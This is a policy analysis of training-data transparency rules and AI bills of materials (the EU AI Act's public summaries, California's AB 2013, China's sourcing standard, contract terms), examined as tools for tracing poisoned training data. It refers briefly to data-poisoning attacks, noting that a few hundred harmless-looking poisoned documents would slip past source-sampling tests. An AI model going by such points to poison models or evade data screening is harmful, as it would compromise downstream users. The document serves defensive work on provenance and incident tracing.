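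California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, and whether the developer cleaned the data. The dates could rule out poisoning by an attack that began after the developer stopped collecting data. However, the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can describe its main source simply as "public web pages."

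China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require developers to use data from lawful sources and to explain those sources to regulators on request. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers should sample each source before collecting from it and avoid it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That test might exclude a website full of banned material, but it would not detect 250 poisoned documents among billions, particularly if each one looked harmless.

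### Two ways to increase adoption

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to encourage both the supply of AIBOMs and the demand for them. On the supply side, developers, buyers and security researchers would agree on a minimum set of fields, as they did for SBOMs. The model legislation in their memo gives an official 540 days to finalise the list. Within another 180 days, government contracts for AI systems would have to require an AIBOM that follows the list. If everyone met the deadlines, the requirement would begin about two years after the law passed.

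Buyers would start sooner by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their models, datasets and software. Suppliers wouldn't have to share the inventory, but they would have to use it to assess new risks and answer customers' questions. Friedman and Leiserson cite the payment card industry's security standard, which already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software but doesn't specify the inventory's format. They also cite a US law that requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies.

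Each approach has weaknesses, so the recommendation is to combine them. If no customer demands the result, the supply-side talks could drag on or produce nothing of practical use. If buyers demand AIBOMs before there is agreement on what they should contain, suppliers will have to prepare different versions for different customers and may oppose the idea. With an internal inventory, the customer must also take the supplier's word that it exists and is accurate, though laws against false claims give some protection.

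For poisoning, the demand-side proposal is more useful in the short term. A buyer could ask whether a model's training data included webcrawl-2025-12, and the supplier could answer without publishing its sources. But the proposal relies on contracts and regulation of suppliers, and a company that downloads a free model usually has no contract that entitles it to an answer. The gardening company could not have made harbour-3b's developer reply. The EU's public summary requirement does cover free models, but the summary doesn't have to be precise enough to answer the buyer's question.

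### Contract terms for buyers

Lawyers have begun to write similar demands into contracts. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* advises manufacturers to define the AIBOM's contents in the contract and to require a history of the model's training, data and security tests. The supplier should update both records when it retrains the model or changes an important dataset, and notify the customer before the change reaches production. It should also promise that the records are accurate, report any problem with the data, and obtain the same information from its own suppliers.

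If a supplier refuses to reveal a detail, the law firm suggests escrow, in which a third party holds the information and releases it under agreed conditions. Other options are an independent security review and disclosure to a few people under stricter confidentiality terms. Escrow suits poisoning cases well because the buyer needs the list of sources only after somebody finds a poisoned one. The record would have to be detailed and current, however, and somebody would have to check it before an emergency.

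Foley & Lardner's suggested wording is too loose because it would let a supplier list "datasets or dataset categories", and a category such as "web text" would be useless in an investigation. A buyer worried about poisoning should ask for dataset versions, crawl snapshots and filter versions, with unknown entries marked as such. Buyers can easily check whether a bill of materials exists and has the right format, as Friedman and Leiserson argue, but a correctly formatted CycloneDX file can contain no datasets at all. Foley & Lardner also cautions that a supplier's own statements may not be good enough evidence for a major lawsuit or a forensic investigation.

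### How many models have a record

The best recent figures are for the public summaries of training data that the EU requires. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the legal duty. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI and Google had published brief descriptions of training data with new models, but according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, these fell far short of what the EU's form required.

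Publication increased when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most developers named Common Crawl without giving a version, and none identified the websites it had crawled. Two of the three researchers behind the January study also work at the lab.

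On 29 August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but lacked it. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Neither list includes Alibaba's Qwen models, which many derivative models are based on. Some summaries listed as missing may be on pages the researchers didn't find.

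The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency. Six received an A or A+, nine a B+ or B, 46 a C+ or C, and three a D+ or D. The six graded A or A+ came from four European developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not whether anyone could trace a poisoned source. Blankvoort and colleagues checked each summary against up to 242 points, such as whether it named a contact person and used clear language. Bria 3.2, an image generator, scored 87% for transparency partly because its developer used only licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. If someone poisoned a licensed image collection, the summary might not name that collection.

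IBM already signs some of its Granite models, but the December tracker listed Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2 as lacking the required training data summary. IBM may describe their data elsewhere.

Older figures suggest that many uploaders to model hubs provide even less. A study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card. Uploaders usually name datasets in the model card, so the share of models that named theirs was probably lower. Hugging Face has grown enormously since then, so the percentage may have changed.

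Automatic tools can't fill these gaps. A program that builds an AIBOM from a model's hub page can copy a dataset's name into the right field, but if the uploader never named the dataset, the field stays blank. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell AIBOM tools, at least two open-source projects make them, and more than one major contractor claims to use AIBOMs internally. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting AIBOMs contain useful information about training data.

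### Why developers withhold their sources

Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to keep their training data secret. With a list of scraped websites, publishers would know whom to sue and could prove their case more easily. The AI Accountability Lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and that Anthropic's public summaries name no scraped domains. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* suggests that disclosure could expose OpenAI and its competitors to very large claims. EU lawmakers would answer that the summary is meant in part to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so the risk of a lawsuit can't excuse a developer from publishing one.

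Developers also regard their data as a trade secret. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says companies used to disclose more, and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. The EU form already allows for trade secrets by not requiring the exact mix of sources. How a developer filters and combines its data may well be valuable to competitors, but the names of the Common Crawl snapshots it used are much less so, since anyone can download the same files.

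Companies have also officially cited technical complexity, saying they cannot trace every source precisely, according to Génération-NT. That may be true of older models, whose developers didn't expect to need such records. The EU lets those developers leave gaps if they explain them. Complexity is a poor excuse for a new model, because recording a dataset's name and version when downloading it takes almost no effort. A developer that can't identify its sources also can't tell its customers whether a poisoned dataset affects them.

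Cost is a better argument against detailed records than against basic ones. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source teams can publish a summary, well-funded companies can too. But this doesn't address the risk of lawsuits. Naming sources is riskier for a company whose right to use its data is in dispute than for a team that trains on openly licensed text.

A confidential record would avoid much of this conflict, because tracing poisoned data doesn't require publishing every source. Developers could keep a full list of documents and let a regulator or independent auditor search it after an incident, much as the US connected vehicles rule lets the Commerce Department ask for a company's records. A court could still order a developer to hand over the list in a copyright case, so developers would have a reason to record as little as possible unless the law required a full list.
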